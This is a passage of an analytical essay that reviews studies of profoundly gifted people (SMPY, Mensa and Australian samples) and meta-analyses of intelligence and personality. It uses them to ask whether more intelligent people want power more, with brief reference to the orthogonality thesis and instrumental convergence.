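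The number of executives is also uncertain. McCabe and colleagues searched the web in 2016 and 2017 for the careers of all 714 doctoral students, and found two men and two women who were senior executives at Fortune 500 companies. In the survey that began in 2017, about three men and eleven women from the same group were classified this way, although only 525 people replied. Perhaps some respondents overstated their positions, or the researchers used a broader definition of senior executive when they classified the answers. The two counts of tenured professors are much closer, with 81 in the web search and about 72 in the survey. The number of executives also depends on which companies are included. In the 2014 report on the two older groups, *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later*, 2.3% of their members, or about 38 people, were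 top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies, but only about 11 of them were at Fortune 500 companies.

The small percentages in the table can still reflect a large advantage, because top jobs at big companies are far rarer among everyone else. Suppose that each Fortune 500 company has 20 top executives and that men in their fifties hold half of these jobs. Then about one American man in 4,000 of that age has such a job, compared with one in 33 of the profoundly gifted men. If each company has 200 such executives instead, the profoundly gifted men are still about 12 times as likely as other men to be among them. Some of that advantage must come from their schooling and their families.

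### Where the talent went

By 50, the 334 profoundly gifted people who replied had published 5,325 refereed articles and 88 books and obtained 497 patents. A profoundly gifted man was about five times as likely to hold a patent as to be a Fortune 500 executive or senior official, and 11 times as likely to have published a refereed article. These ratios partly reflect difficulty, since publishing one article is much easier than becoming a chief executive. Patents and books are easier to compare with the public's record because we know roughly how common they are. About 1% of American adults hold a patent, compared with 18.6% of the profoundly gifted men and 5.6% of the women. About 0.9% of adults have written a book, compared with 8.0% of the profoundly gifted men and 9.9% of the women.

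In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Kell, Lubinski and Benbow followed 320 profoundly gifted people to about age 38, using surveys for education and income and web searches for jobs and achievements. By then 44% had a doctorate in research, medicine or law, and 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities, including Harvard, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology. There were 19 physicians and 14 attorneys. One participant was the chief executive of a firm that engineered antibodies, another was associate director of a hospital's organ-transplant centre, and a third advised the president of the United States on national policy. But one was a gunnery sergeant in the Marines, and another ran a region for a chauffeur service. At 33, the 225 people who reported their incomes earned between $1,200 and $1.4 million, with a median of $80,000.

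Lubinski and Benbow report similar results for a second group, 259 profoundly gifted people whom Duke University found through its own talent search. Of these, 37% earned doctorates, 7.5% had tenure at a college or university and 9% held patents. Those with the most striking careers included a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court, an associate chief counsel of a federal agency, the president of a chamber of commerce in a rich city and a professional poker player. Several of them, like the president's adviser in SMPY, advised or represented powerful people.

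A few people accounted for much of the output. In Kell and colleagues' sample, one person was responsible for 500 of the 872 musical productions, and seven people received more than three-quarters of all the grant money. Power is probably concentrated in a few people too, and if so, averages and percentages are poor measures of it. If one participant in 300 ran a company with 100,000 employees, that person might command more people than all the others combined, but would add only a third of a percentage point to the table.

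Research grants provide a modest test of the means claim, since many scientists need money for their work whether or not they enjoy having it. Among men, the share with a grant from the National Science Foundation rose from 3.3% in the top 1% to 4.8% in the top 0.5% and 8.4% in the top 0.01%. This fits the means claim, but it would also happen if abler men were more likely to become scientists. The average amount per man, including grants from the National Institutes of Health and counting men with no grant as zero, was about $395,000 in the top 1%, $130,000 in the top 0.5% and $334,000 in the top 0.01%. Presumably a few very large medical grants explain the high figure for the top 1%. A proper test would compare people in the same kind of research, which the published totals do not allow.

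The list of high-impact positions also has no category for elected office or for founders of companies outside the Fortune 500. Yet 14 of the 320 people in Kell and colleagues' sample had founded a company by age 38, and one of these founders had raised more than $65 million from investors. Web searches are also more likely to find professors than managers, because professors' publications are public and managers' promotions often aren't.

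More seriously, the published results count only positions that people reached. A participant who ran for Congress and lost, or who tried for ten years to become chief executive and was passed over, looks the same in these figures as one who never considered either position. The small number of commanding positions could therefore mean that few of the gifted wanted power, or that many wanted it and failed to get it. The counts also cannot test the success claim, because they do not show how many people tried.

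### What set the later scientific leaders apart

The doctoral students had similar ability and training, which makes them useful for studying motives. McCabe and colleagues classified 152 of the 714 as leaders in science and engineering 25 years after they joined the study. A person could qualify with a tenured post at a research-intensive university, a senior position at a Fortune 500 company or in government, 20 patents, 75 publications or $2.75 million in grants. The researchers also included eight people, one of them an astronaut, on their own judgement. Most of the leaders were eminent researchers rather than bosses. Eighty-one had tenured posts, four were senior executives and 14 were senior officials.

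The leaders and the others had done equally well on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the test for entry to graduate school. That is weak evidence that ability made no difference, because the test was too easy for them, and about 30% of the men got the highest possible score in mathematics. The leaders also hadn't received noticeably more special schooling or prizes before graduate school.

They did differ in personality. At about 25, the students had ticked the adjectives that described them on a list of 300. Both the men and the women who later became leaders had scored higher on dominance and self-confidence. These descriptions date from before the careers began, unlike the 1940 ratings of Terman's A and C men. The differences were small to medium, and McCabe and colleagues compared the groups on well over a hundred scales, so chance alone would produce several apparent differences.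 But a difference that appears in both sexes and on related scales is less likely to be due to chance.

"Dominance" on this list differs from the desire to coerce people, which Suessenbach and colleagues also call dominance. The future leaders were more assertive, but also more cooperative and reliable in their approach to work. The psychologist Robert Hogan, who saw the profiles, doubted that these qualities were the main reason for the leaders' success. He thought it more likely that a lack of them had held some of the others back.

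The students had also taken a test of six values, one of which, "political", covers personal influence, power and fame. Leaders and non-leaders did not differ on it. The only significant difference was that the male leaders gave more weight to "theoretical" values, meaning the discovery of truth. The leaders were more forceful than their classmates, and they may also have wanted power more without the test showing it. Everyone's scores on the six values add up to 240, so a point more for truth means a point less for something else. A student who wanted both truth and power more than her classmates did could therefore get the same "political" score. The male leaders had also attached more importance than other men to being a leader in their community, although the female leaders had not. They were more willing to work long hours as well.

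These results fit the means claim fairly well, since an assertive scientist is probably better at getting a post, a laboratory and a grant, whatever she wants them for. But assertiveness may partly be a liking for influence, and a test that makes people rank power against truth would tend to miss that liking in scientists.

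## What do profoundly gifted adults want, and are they satisfied?

Few of the profoundly gifted reached commanding positions, but that doesn't show how many wanted one. In the survey at about age 50, SMPY's researchers also asked participants what they cared about and how satisfied they were. If the appetite claim is true, participants should place a high value on influence over others, and the most able should value it most.

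### Family, work and hours

Participants described in their own words what made their lives worth living and, in a separate question, what mattered most for their fulfilment. Two judges sorted the answers. Among the profoundly gifted, 68% of the men and 75% of the women said that family made life worth living, while 18% and 25% named work. The table gives the figures for all four groups. An answer that mentioned both family and work counts in both columns.

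| Group | Worth living: family | Worth living: work | Fulfilment: family | Fulfilment: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, men | 60% | 12% | 33% | 10% |
| Top 1%, women | 69% | 14% | 37% | 11% |
| Top 0.5%, men | 60% | 20% | 46% | 18% |
| Top 0.5%, women | 66% | 18% | 42% | 17% |
| Top 0.01%, men | 68% | 18% | 49% | 19% |
| Top 0.01%, women | 75% | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| Doctoral students, men | 65% | 21% | 45% | 21% |
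| Doctoral students, women | 74% | 23% | 40% | 17% |

The profoundly gifted named work as something that makes life worth living more often than the top 1% did, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. But the top 1% group was about five years older when it answered, and people closer to retirement may care less about their jobs. The top 0.5% were about the same age as the profoundly gifted. The men in those two groups hardly differ, and the difference between the women is small enough to be chance. People who name work may also mean the subject rather than the job, as a mathematician probably would.

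Participants also listed what they were proudest of. Profoundly gifted women came closest to ranking work equally with family, with 49% putting something about family first and 37% something about work. Among profoundly gifted men, 67% put family first and 22% put work first. These answers are hard to compare with those of the two older groups, whose percentages add up to 120 or more, presumably because many more of their answers counted as both family and work.

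In the survey, men gave higher ratings than women to earning a high income, taking risks, making an impact and being the best in their field. Women gave higher ratings to part-time work, close relationships and time for the community, and agreed more strongly that nobody should go without. The sexes did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to improve the human condition. The pattern was similar in all four groups and resembles the one in the general population. People of similar ability can therefore differ in how much they want success, but the pattern is no evidence about whether ability itself makes people want it more. Testing that would require comparing average ratings across the ability groups, and the published article charts only the gaps between men and women.

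Profoundly gifted men estimated that they had spent 48.3 hours a week on work and career development over the previous 15 years, and the women estimated 43.6. In the top 1% and top 0.5% groups combined, the men had reported 51 hours and the women 40. Participants also gave the most hours they would work in their ideal job. Fewer than 10% of the profoundly gifted men were unwilling to work 40 hours a week, compared with about 25% of the women. In the other two groups, the shares were 7% of men and 30% of women.

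Nobody can remember accurately how many hours a week they worked over 15 years, but there is no obvious reason why the most able people should remember less accurately than the rest. If greater ability brought a much stronger desire for rank or success, the profoundly gifted should have worked longer hours than the others, or at least been willing to. The women did, by three or four hours a week, but the men's hours were lower by a similar amount. The profoundly gifted may also get more done in an hour, so similar hours could hide a difference in what they were trying to achieve.

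### Different goals at a similar level of ability

By 50, people may have adjusted their values to fit the careers they ended up with. But SMPY also recorded what some participants valued at 13, before they had careers. These children took the same test as the doctoral students, which measures theoretical, political, economic, aesthetic, social and religious values.

Achter, Lubinski and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities*, used the SAT scores and values scores of 432 gifted adolescents to predict whether they would take degrees in mathematics and science, in the humanities, or in something else. They used discriminant analysis, which weights each score so that the weighted totals separate the groups as well as possible. Predictions based on both kinds of score were better than predictions based on SAT scores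 alone.

Twenty years later, *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) applied the same weights to the careers of 677 participants who had scored in the top 1% in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 433 were male. The paper counted people as eminent if they had done something rare by 50, such as becoming a full professor at a research-intensive university, a Fortune 500 executive, a distinguished judge or a prize-winning journalist. About 10% of the participants qualified, according to the blog post *Annals of Psychometry* (2019), whose writer guesses that one person in a thousand would qualify in the general population.

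The patterns of ability and values that had pointed towards science or the humanities at 13 also distinguished the kinds of eminence people later achieved. This was a demanding test because the researchers could not adjust the weights to fit the careers. The same patterns also distinguished kinds of eminence in a second sample of 605 doctoral students, who had taken the tests early in graduate school. This agrees with Lubinski and Benbow's (2006) view that theoretical values, along with mathematical and spatial ability, distinguish promising scientists.

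People of similar, very high intelligence want different things, and these differences can influence their choices for decades. SMPY's directors add that gifted people's interests vary about as widely as anyone else's. This variation is what we would expect if the orthogonality thesis holds among humans, and it counts against the idea that intelligent people all come to want the same thing, such as truth or power.

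The evidence has limits, though. People's goals were related to their abilities in these samples, since those who are stronger in verbal reasoning than in mathematics tend to prefer subjects outside science. The top 1% also covers a wide range of ability, so the participants were only roughly equal in intelligence. And they were all humans choosing among six familiar human values, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about every possible mind.

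The study is less informative about instrumental convergence. A physicist, a judge and a hospital director have different goals, but all three may gain staff, money and a say in other people's affairs while pursuing them. But Bernstein and his colleagues counted people as eminent partly because they held posts of this kind, so we should expect the eminent participants to hold them. About 90% of the sample had similar ability and did not become eminent. We don't know whether they declined such posts, failed to get them or had goals that did not require them.

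### Are they satisfied?

The survey at age 50 included several standard questionnaires on well-being. One asks people how strongly they agree with five statements, such as that their lives are close to their ideal. Men and women in all four groups, including the profoundly gifted, scored in the top quarter of the normative samples (the groups used to establish typical scores) on several measures. Among the profoundly gifted, men's and women's scores did not differ.

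The profoundly gifted had reasons besides their intelligence to be satisfied. About 80% of those who gave their marital status were married, and the typical household income was at least $200,000. Unhappy people may also have been less willing to fill in a long survey about their lives. The scores therefore show only that very high ability is compatible with a satisfying life, not that it produces one.

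#### Does success make people miserable?

Sigmund Freud thought that success could make people ill, and in 1916 he described patients who were "wrecked by success". One was an academic who waited years to replace his mentor, got the post, decided he was unworthy of it and fell into a long depression. If this happened often, clever people would have a good reason to avoid high positions even if they wanted them.

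SMPY's researchers tested the idea on 1,826 members of the three gifted groups. They compared the top quarter of earners in each group with the other three-quarters, separately for men and women. Among the profoundly gifted, the top quarter started at $320,000 for men and $200,000 for women. The high earners scored higher on four measures of psychological well-being in all 24 comparisons, although only nine differences were statistically significant. Among 496 of the doctoral students, high earners scored higher in all eight comparisons, seven of them significantly. The high earners in the gifted groups also rated their physical health better, by 0.2 to 0.55 of a standard deviation. They were about as satisfied with their partners as the lower earners were, with averages above 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

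The researchers measured income and well-being at the same time, so this test could miss people who were harmed by success. A banker who broke down at 42 and left his job would appear at 50 among the lower earners, which would make the high earners look healthier. Good health may also help people earn more. So success may well have wrecked some people's lives. But if this were common among gifted people, we would expect at least some sign of strain in those who still held well-paid jobs, and there is very little. High-earning women in the top 1% group were more likely to have divorced, and high earners in several groups drank somewhat more.

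#### Does intelligence itself bring satisfaction?

SMPY has no comparison group of ordinary ability, so it can't show whether intelligence makes people more satisfied. Bergold, Wirthwein and colleagues (2015), in *Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?*, tested 655 pupils at German academic high schools. They matched the gifted pupils with classmates of average ability on age, sex and parents' education. The two groups differed in life satisfaction by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

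Bergold and colleagues also review earlier research, most of which found almost no correlation between intelligence and life satisfaction in either children or adults. In the adult study they consider soundest, which compared gifted and non-gifted Germans of similar age, sex and social position, the gifted were more satisfied by 0.16 of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen gifted adult would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen non-gifted one about 55% of the time. The sample had 101 gifted adults and 91 others, so the true difference could easily be zero.

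Few good studies compare gifted adults with people who are not gifted. *Systematic Literature Review* (Schlegler, 2022) found 40 studies of gifted adults at work, half of which came from Terman's study or SMPY. Only four of the 40 included people who were not gifted.

Studies of Mensa, a society for people with IQs of 130 or more, give a gloomier picture. *Crisis of Meaning and Subjective Well-Being* (Vötter, 2019) followed 100 German and Austrian members for four years, along with 52 Austrians who had earned their doctorates with the country's highest academic honour. The Mensa members were more likely to feel that their lives were empty and to suffer from it. An earlier study that Vötter cites found this in 15% of gifted adults, almost four times the share among high achievers or in the general population. In *Bringing Giftedness to Bear* (Vötter and Schnell, 2019), the Mensa members also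 reported a weaker sense of meaning and less self-control, even after adjusting for age, sex and family status. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in well-being (cheerfulness and energy in everyday life).

Mensa members are not a typical sample of gifted people. Someone with brilliant colleagues has less reason to join a club to meet clever people, so Mensa probably attracts a disproportionate number of people who feel out of place. These studies are therefore better evidence about gifted people who seek out a group like Mensa than about gifted people in general. The first round was also small, with only 148 members taking part.

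Vötter and Schnell describe interviews in which gifted adults said they felt like misfits, or that their employers ignored or misunderstood them. These people wanted company, recognition and suitable work. Recognition is a form of status, but nothing in their complaints suggests a frustrated wish to control others.

In 1983, the psychologist and education researcher Miraca Gross began following people of much higher ability, Australian children with IQs of 160 or more, which she says fewer than 1 in 10,000 people reach. Twenty years on, Gross (2006) reported in *Exceptionally Gifted Children* that the 60 participants differed considerably in life satisfaction, self-esteem and social relationships, depending on how far their schools had let them skip ahead. Several of those who had stayed with their age group found it very hard to keep friends. Six had gone to counselling, and doctors had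 treated two of them for severe depression.

Schools did not choose at random which children to move up. They may have preferred those who were already confident and sociable, or given way to the most persistent parents, and either could explain part of the difference. As a partial check, Vanderbilt University's *Academic acceleration has no negative long-term effects on the psychological well-being* (2020) reports that SMPY participants who had skipped grades or graduated early suffered no lasting harm. That is reassuring about acceleration, but it doesn't establish that holding children back is harmful, as Gross believed. Her study does show that people in the top 1 in 10,000 can be quite unhappy, so being that clever doesn't guarantee the high scores found in SMPY.

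### Modest wants, or large wants already met?

SMPY's participants may be satisfied because they never wanted much power or wealth, or because they wanted a great deal and got it. The difference matters because people whose large wants are already met might fight for power if circumstances changed, and would have more reason to than people with modest wants.

If most of the profoundly gifted had wanted a high position, the four-fifths who did not reach one should be noticeably less satisfied than the fifth who did. SMPY's researchers compared the well-being of people in high-impact occupations with that of the rest of the group. Only a few of the differences were significant, although all of those favoured the people in high-impact occupations. This result fits modest ambitions better than large ones. But only about 52 of the profoundly gifted men held such a position, and a comparison that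 small would miss a gap of 0.3 of a standard deviation about half the time. People also get used to what they have, so a lawyer who hoped at 35 to become a judge may sincerely say at 50 that she would have hated it.

It is also plausible that these people wanted a lot and got it. Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Academically Gifted Men and Women Have Differing Views* (2014) quotes Benbow's comment on the two older groups that both sexes had used their abilities to create resources, and that "with those resources come choice and the ability to exercise preferences." This is close to the means claim. On this view, a gifted woman who works three days a week and spends the rest of her time with her children can do so because she has already acquired enough resources to live as she likes.

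The participants' goals probably did not require ever more money or influence, since so many were content with an ordinary professional income and no great authority. The highest earners were somewhat happier than the rest, but the rest were still happier than most people. Profoundly gifted men were the best paid of the four groups, yet 17% of them were not working full time, compared with 10% or 11% of the less able men. Some may have been ill or out of work, but others could presumably afford to stop.

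The most plausible reading is that high ability helped many participants get what they wanted, and that what they wanted did not require real power. They wanted interesting work, a comfortable family life and freedom to decide how to spend their time. These goals are ambitious by ordinary standards but modest compared with what a person could do with power. The less happy Mensa members and the Australians whose schools held them back also fit this reading, because they mostly lacked suitable work and friends. A better test would record how much people wanted to lead when they were young and then check, decades later, whether those who wanted to lead and failed were less satisfied than those who never wanted to.

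### Can we trust what people say they want?

Answers to the question of what makes life worth living are likely to understate the desire for power, though we can't say by how much. Someone who lives for power over other people has good reason to give a more respectable answer, such as "my family", even in a confidential survey, and some people don't notice their own motives. There is no particular reason to think the profoundly gifted understate this desire more than the top 1% do, so comparisons between those groups should be less distorted than the percentages themselves.

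When asked what makes life worth living, people also tend to name the goals they value for their own sake and leave out the means to them. Profoundly gifted men mostly named family, yet they reported spending 48.3 hours a week on their careers and 33.6 on family and household. The researchers suggest that men and women act on the same commitment to family in different ways. A father who works late to pay for his children's education is pursuing money as a means, but he would have no reason to mention it, so his silence would not be evidence against the means claim.

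What people want also changes as they age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses two German surveys that followed people for more than 25 years, found that people came to care more about others and the wider world. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* found systematic differences in values between the ages of 18 and 75, but it compared people of different ages, so some of the differences may be between generations. A profoundly gifted person who puts family first at 50 may have cared more about getting ahead at 25, when people usually start making the decisions that lead to high office.

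The values that children reported at 13 helped to predict their fields at 50, so stated goals have some connection with what people go on to do. But they may be a better guide to the direction of a career than to how far someone will rise in it. *Privileges among the privileged*, which followed German high-school pupils from 16 to 66, found that their life goals at 16 did not have the expected positive effect on either their occupational prestige or their income at 30.

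## Do more intelligent people in general want power more?

SMPY's researchers could compare the top 1% with the top 0.01%, but not with people of ordinary ability. If the desire for power rises gradually with intelligence, much of the rise would happen below SMPY's cutoff. Samples of the general population cover that part of the range, but they include too few exceptionally able people to replace studies of the gifted.

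### Pooling a century of studies

The largest collection of such samples is in Stanek and Ones's *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), a book-length meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Stanek, Ones and their helpers spent five years screening more than 3 million search results, and also asked researchers and test publishers for unpublished data. They ended up with 1,325 studies, which supplied 60,690 correlations between personality and ability from about 2 million people. The participants came from more than 50 countries, but two-thirds of the correlations are American. About a third come from community samples, 30% from students and almost a quarter from employees, job applicants and members of the armed forces. The studies date from 1925 to 2013, according to the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*,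 which holds the data.

Stanek and Ones accepted only objective tests of ability and questionnaires in which people described themselves. They excluded children under 12, psychiatric patients and studies that picked people for extreme scores. That last rule should exclude groups like Terman's and SMPY's, so these results are largely separate from the evidence on the gifted.

They then corrected each average correlation for measurement error. The reliability of a test, written $r_{xx}$ or $r_{yy}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the test ranks people. The correction is

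$$\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}}\,\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

The two square roots average 0.94 for general mental ability and 0.88 for ambition, so the observed correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / (0.94 × 0.88), or 0.06.

They did not correct for range restriction, because most of the studies didn't report enough information, but the correction would hardly change weak correlations. They cite research showing that the way people sort into different jobs narrows the spread of ability by about 10%, which would shrink a true correlation of 0.067 to 0.060.

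### Ambition, dominance and curiosity

The table gives the average corrected correlations with general mental ability from *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), an appendix to the book. The range is where Stanek and Ones would expect most true correlations to fall in new studies. The last column, from *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), leaves out Project Talent, a huge 1960 survey of American high-school students.

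| Trait | Samples | People | Correlation | Range | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 78 | 46,473 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Dominance | 159 | 418,630 | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Achievement striving | 132 | 69,656 | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Narcissism | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 17 | 3,247 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 | 0.01 |
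| Industriousness | 89 | 383,960 | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Need for cognition | 29 | 9,476 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Interest in ideas | 83 | 27,990 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ambition here means taking initiative, competing and pursuing goals with a strong will. With a correlation of 0.06, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more ambitious about 52% of the time. The correlation is close to the coefficient of 0.09 in Terman's sample, although that coefficient comes from comparing people with similar personalities and backgrounds.

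The average for ambition is fairly precise, but the range is wide, so the correlation probably differs a lot between kinds of study. Abler people may be clearly more ambitious in some settings and less ambitious in others. Part of the variation may come from the questionnaires. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) criticised Stanek's earlier doctoral thesis for grouping together scales that differ in important ways, and the later book also pools many different scales. They analysed four widely used families of questionnaires separately in their own meta-analysis of 162,636 people, and they too found that intellectual engagement was among the traits most closely related to intelligence.

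The best evidence for a link between intelligence and something like a desire for power comes from dominance scales, which measure, roughly, how forceful people are and how readily they take charge. Anglim and colleagues mention that an earlier meta-analysis by Wolf and Ackerman also found a positive link between intelligence and traits related to dominance. But Stanek and Ones began their search with the studies in that meta-analysis, among others, so the two results are not independent. Assertiveness, a closely related trait, had a correlation of −0.03 with general mental ability, though that figure is based on only 2,061 people.

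Leaving out Project Talent barely changes the average for dominance, but it widens the range to between −0.03 and 0.24. The original range was narrow largely because about 354,500 of the 418,630 people came from this one survey. The correlation with intelligence falls from 0.32 to 0.13 for industriousness, from 0.23 to 0.09 for activity, from 0.25 to 0.15 for self-esteem, and from 0.26 to −0.01 for compassion. The apparent findings that intelligent people are much more hardworking and compassionate than others therefore depend heavily on American teenagers in 1960. The figures for ambition, achievement striving and interest in ideas don't change, because they included no data from Project Talent.

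Intelligence correlates much more strongly with curiosity than with ambition. Its correlation with need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking, is over four times as large as its correlation with ambition. Intelligence also correlates fairly strongly (0.37) with "achievement via independence", the drive to achieve in settings that leave people free to work in their own way. This combination would suit a research scientist better than someone climbing the ranks of a large organisation.

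### What a correlation of 0.06 means for the very able

As in Terman's sample, a weak correlation can still matter for people far from the average. Suppose that ability and ambition both follow bell curves and that average ambition rises with ability in a straight line. People who are $z$ standard deviations above average in ability will then be, on average, $\rho z$ above average in ambition, with a spread of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ around that figure. The most ambitious 1% of the population starts at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the share of these people who belong to it is

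$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33 - \rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

People with an IQ of about 145 are three standard deviations above average in ability. With a correlation of 0.06 between ability and ambition, their expected ambition is 3 × 0.06, or 0.18, standard deviations above average. This raises their chance of being among the most ambitious 1% from 1% to about 1.6%. With the correlation of 0.11 for dominance, their chance of being among the most dominant 1% is about 2.2%. Their chance of being among the 1% most interested in ideas is about 11%.

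If we use the two ends of the range for ambition instead of the average, a very able person's chance of being in the most ambitious 1% could be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. So very able people might be several times as likely as other people to be extremely ambitious in some settings, and much less likely in other settings.

Even if intelligence and ambition were positively linked, most extremely ambitious people would have unremarkable IQs, because far more people have ordinary ability. With a correlation of 0.06, about 97% of the most ambitious 1% would have an IQ below 130. The fact that the most ambitious people are rarely the cleverest therefore doesn't show that clever people are less ambitious than others.

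It is a big assumption that the link between intelligence and ambition follows a straight line. A representative group of 46,473 people would include only about 63 at least three standard deviations above average in ability, so the estimate for ambition depends almost entirely on people with much more ordinary scores. Among the very able, the link could become stronger, disappear or reverse. SMPY's figures for commanding positions give no sign that it becomes much stronger, but positions are only indirect evidence of what people want.

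### Does reasoning ability make people ambitious?

Intelligence tests measure both reasoning and knowledge, and ambition seems more closely related to knowledge. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of −0.04 between ambition and fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, based on 57 samples and 52,023 people. Ambition's correlation was 0.13 with verbal ability, which depends heavily on what people have learned, and 0.19 with achievement in mathematics. These two figures come from far fewer people, and the range for verbal ability is −0.08 to 0.35. The pattern is similar but weaker for dominance, which has a correlation of 0.06 with fluid ability and between 0.07 and 0.14 with the various verbal abilities.

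The pattern fits better with the idea that ambitious pupils study harder, and so do better on tests of what they have learned, than with the idea that intelligence makes people ambitious. If it did, we would expect good reasoners to be more ambitious than poor ones. Educated parents might also encourage both ambition and learning. Either explanation would account for some of the small correlation between ambition and general mental ability, even if intelligence had no effect on what people want.

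The results for manipulation are more puzzling because they conflict. Machiavellianism, the tendency to deceive others and ignore social norms for personal gain, had almost no correlation with general mental ability. Its correlation with fluid ability was 0.20, but that figure comes from only three samples and 1,070 people. Its correlation with inductive reasoning, the ability to work out the rule behind a pattern, was 0.13 among 72,153 people in four samples. These results could suggest that good reasoners are more willing to manipulate others. But good reasoners also scored slightly higher on a separate set of scales that measure how far people avoid manipulating others. Scores on those scales had a correlation of 0.09 with fluid ability and 0.08 with inductive reasoning, the latter across 132 samples.

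*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, another meta-analysis, covers 143 studies of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. None of the three traits had a meaningful relationship with general, verbal or nonverbal intelligence, although one component of psychopathy had a small negative correlation. The paper started from the idea that manipulative people might tend to be clever, because manipulating people well takes intelligence. Clever manipulators may also be better at hiding what they are like on a questionnaire, which would make any link look weaker than it is. Still, these results give little support to the idea that intelligence generally makes people want to exploit others.

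### Wanting to coerce, to be admired or to lead

None of these scales measures the power motive directly. A dominance scale shows mainly how a person behaves, so a shy person who longs for power could score low, and a forceful person who simply has strong opinions could score high. Suessenbach and colleagues split the motive into desires to coerce, to be admired and to lead, and found that the three go with quite different personalities. The desire to coerce went with anger and verbal aggression, while the desire to lead went with emotional stability and helpfulness. If more intelligent people had more of one desire and less of another, a single correlation between intelligence and "power" could be close to zero and hide both differences.

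We can make a rough guess from the scales in Stanek and Ones's results that come closest to each desire. For coercion, the closest is probably "grandiosity and intimidation", the belief that one is superior and deserves special treatment. It had a correlation of −0.11 with general mental ability. Narcissism, which includes a desire for admiration, had a correlation of 0.03, but modesty had a correlation of −0.13, so more able people were slightly less modest. For leadership, the closest scale is "managerial potential", with a correlation of 0.27.

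This might mean that intelligent people are more drawn to leading than to coercing. However, managerial potential is the tendency to lead fairly and steadily, which is closer to a talent than to a desire, and someone could lead well without wanting to. Ambitious risk-taking, the pursuit of power or status through dangerous activities regardless of the consequences, is closer to a desire for power. Its correlation with fluid ability was −0.14, but that figure came from only 572 people, and aversion to danger could explain it just as well as indifference to power.

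Evolutionary theory gives no clear prediction either. Suessenbach and colleagues argue that natural selection preserved variation in all three motives because different strategies suit different people. A small, weak person with a strong desire to dominate would pick fights and lose them, and might do better as a trusted friend. They say the strength of a person's motives is not directly linked to their capabilities, which suggests any correlation with intelligence should be weak. But the same example could also support the opposite prediction, because if people gain more from wanting power when they are good at getting it, evolution might have favoured a stronger desire in those clever enough to satisfy it. The most direct way to find out is to give a large, unselected sample both an intelligence test and a questionnaire that separates the three motives.

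### What more intelligent people value

Values are closer to final goals than personality traits are, but Stanek and Ones excluded questionnaires about values. In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, Anglim and Marty (2024) studied the values of 15,552 Australian adults with an average age of 39. Each person took tests of verbal ability and abstract reasoning and completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory distinguishes ten basic values, including power (status and control) and achievement (success and competence).

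The more intelligent participants cared more about self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and less about security, tradition and conformity. Anglim and Marty did not list power or achievement among the values associated with general intelligence. In a sample this large, a correlation of only 0.016 would pass the usual test of statistical significance, so any link with either value was probably very small.

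*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports only weak associations between intelligence and values, most of them from verbal ability. People with better abstract reasoning valued security and tradition less, but their reasoning was not related to any other value, including power. More able participants also cared slightly more about benevolence and universalism. Schwartz's theory places these values opposite power and achievement, so we would expect abler people to care less about them if intelligence made people care much more about power.

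These answers came from job applicants, who had good reason to make themselves look attractive to an employer. Few would want to admit a desire to control their colleagues. Abler applicants may also be better at guessing what an employer wants to hear, which could make them look more benevolent than they are and hide a greater interest in power. But such guessing would seem to require reasoning as well as verbal skill, and abstract reasoning had no link with benevolence. Applicants might also distort their answers differently depending on the job. Someone applying to manage a sales team might exaggerate an interest in achievement that an applicant for a nursing job would play down.

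A more recent study casts some doubt on the idea that intelligent people have kinder values. According to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values*, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh gave ability tests and a questionnaire on six moral values to 1,320 adults. They reported in July 2025 that participants who scored higher on the tests rated all six values as less important, including care and equality. This is hard to reconcile with Anglim and Marty's finding that abler job applicants were more benevolent. The results may differ because Anglim and Marty's participants were applying for jobs, or because the questionnaires measured different things, since a person can think it important to help friends without treating care as a moral principle. The Edinburgh study did not examine the desire for power, and people who care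 less about moral values do not necessarily value control more.

The evidence from the general population therefore counts against a strong version of the appetite claim. A weak version could still be true, particularly given the small correlation between intelligence and dominance. The evidence has no direct bearing on the success claim and little on the means claim, because someone who seeks power only as a means can truthfully report caring little about it.

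## How intelligent are the people who hold power and wealth?

Jonathan Wai, a psychologist who studies talent, told Nature in 2016 that people in the top 1% of ability "really do control our society". The article mentioned Mark Zuckerberg, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Lady Gaga, who all passed through a centre for gifted children that began as an offshoot of SMPY. Wai's remark is about the ability of powerful people. Patel's remark that the physicists are not running the world can also be true, because even if most powerful people are highly able, most highly able people may have little power.

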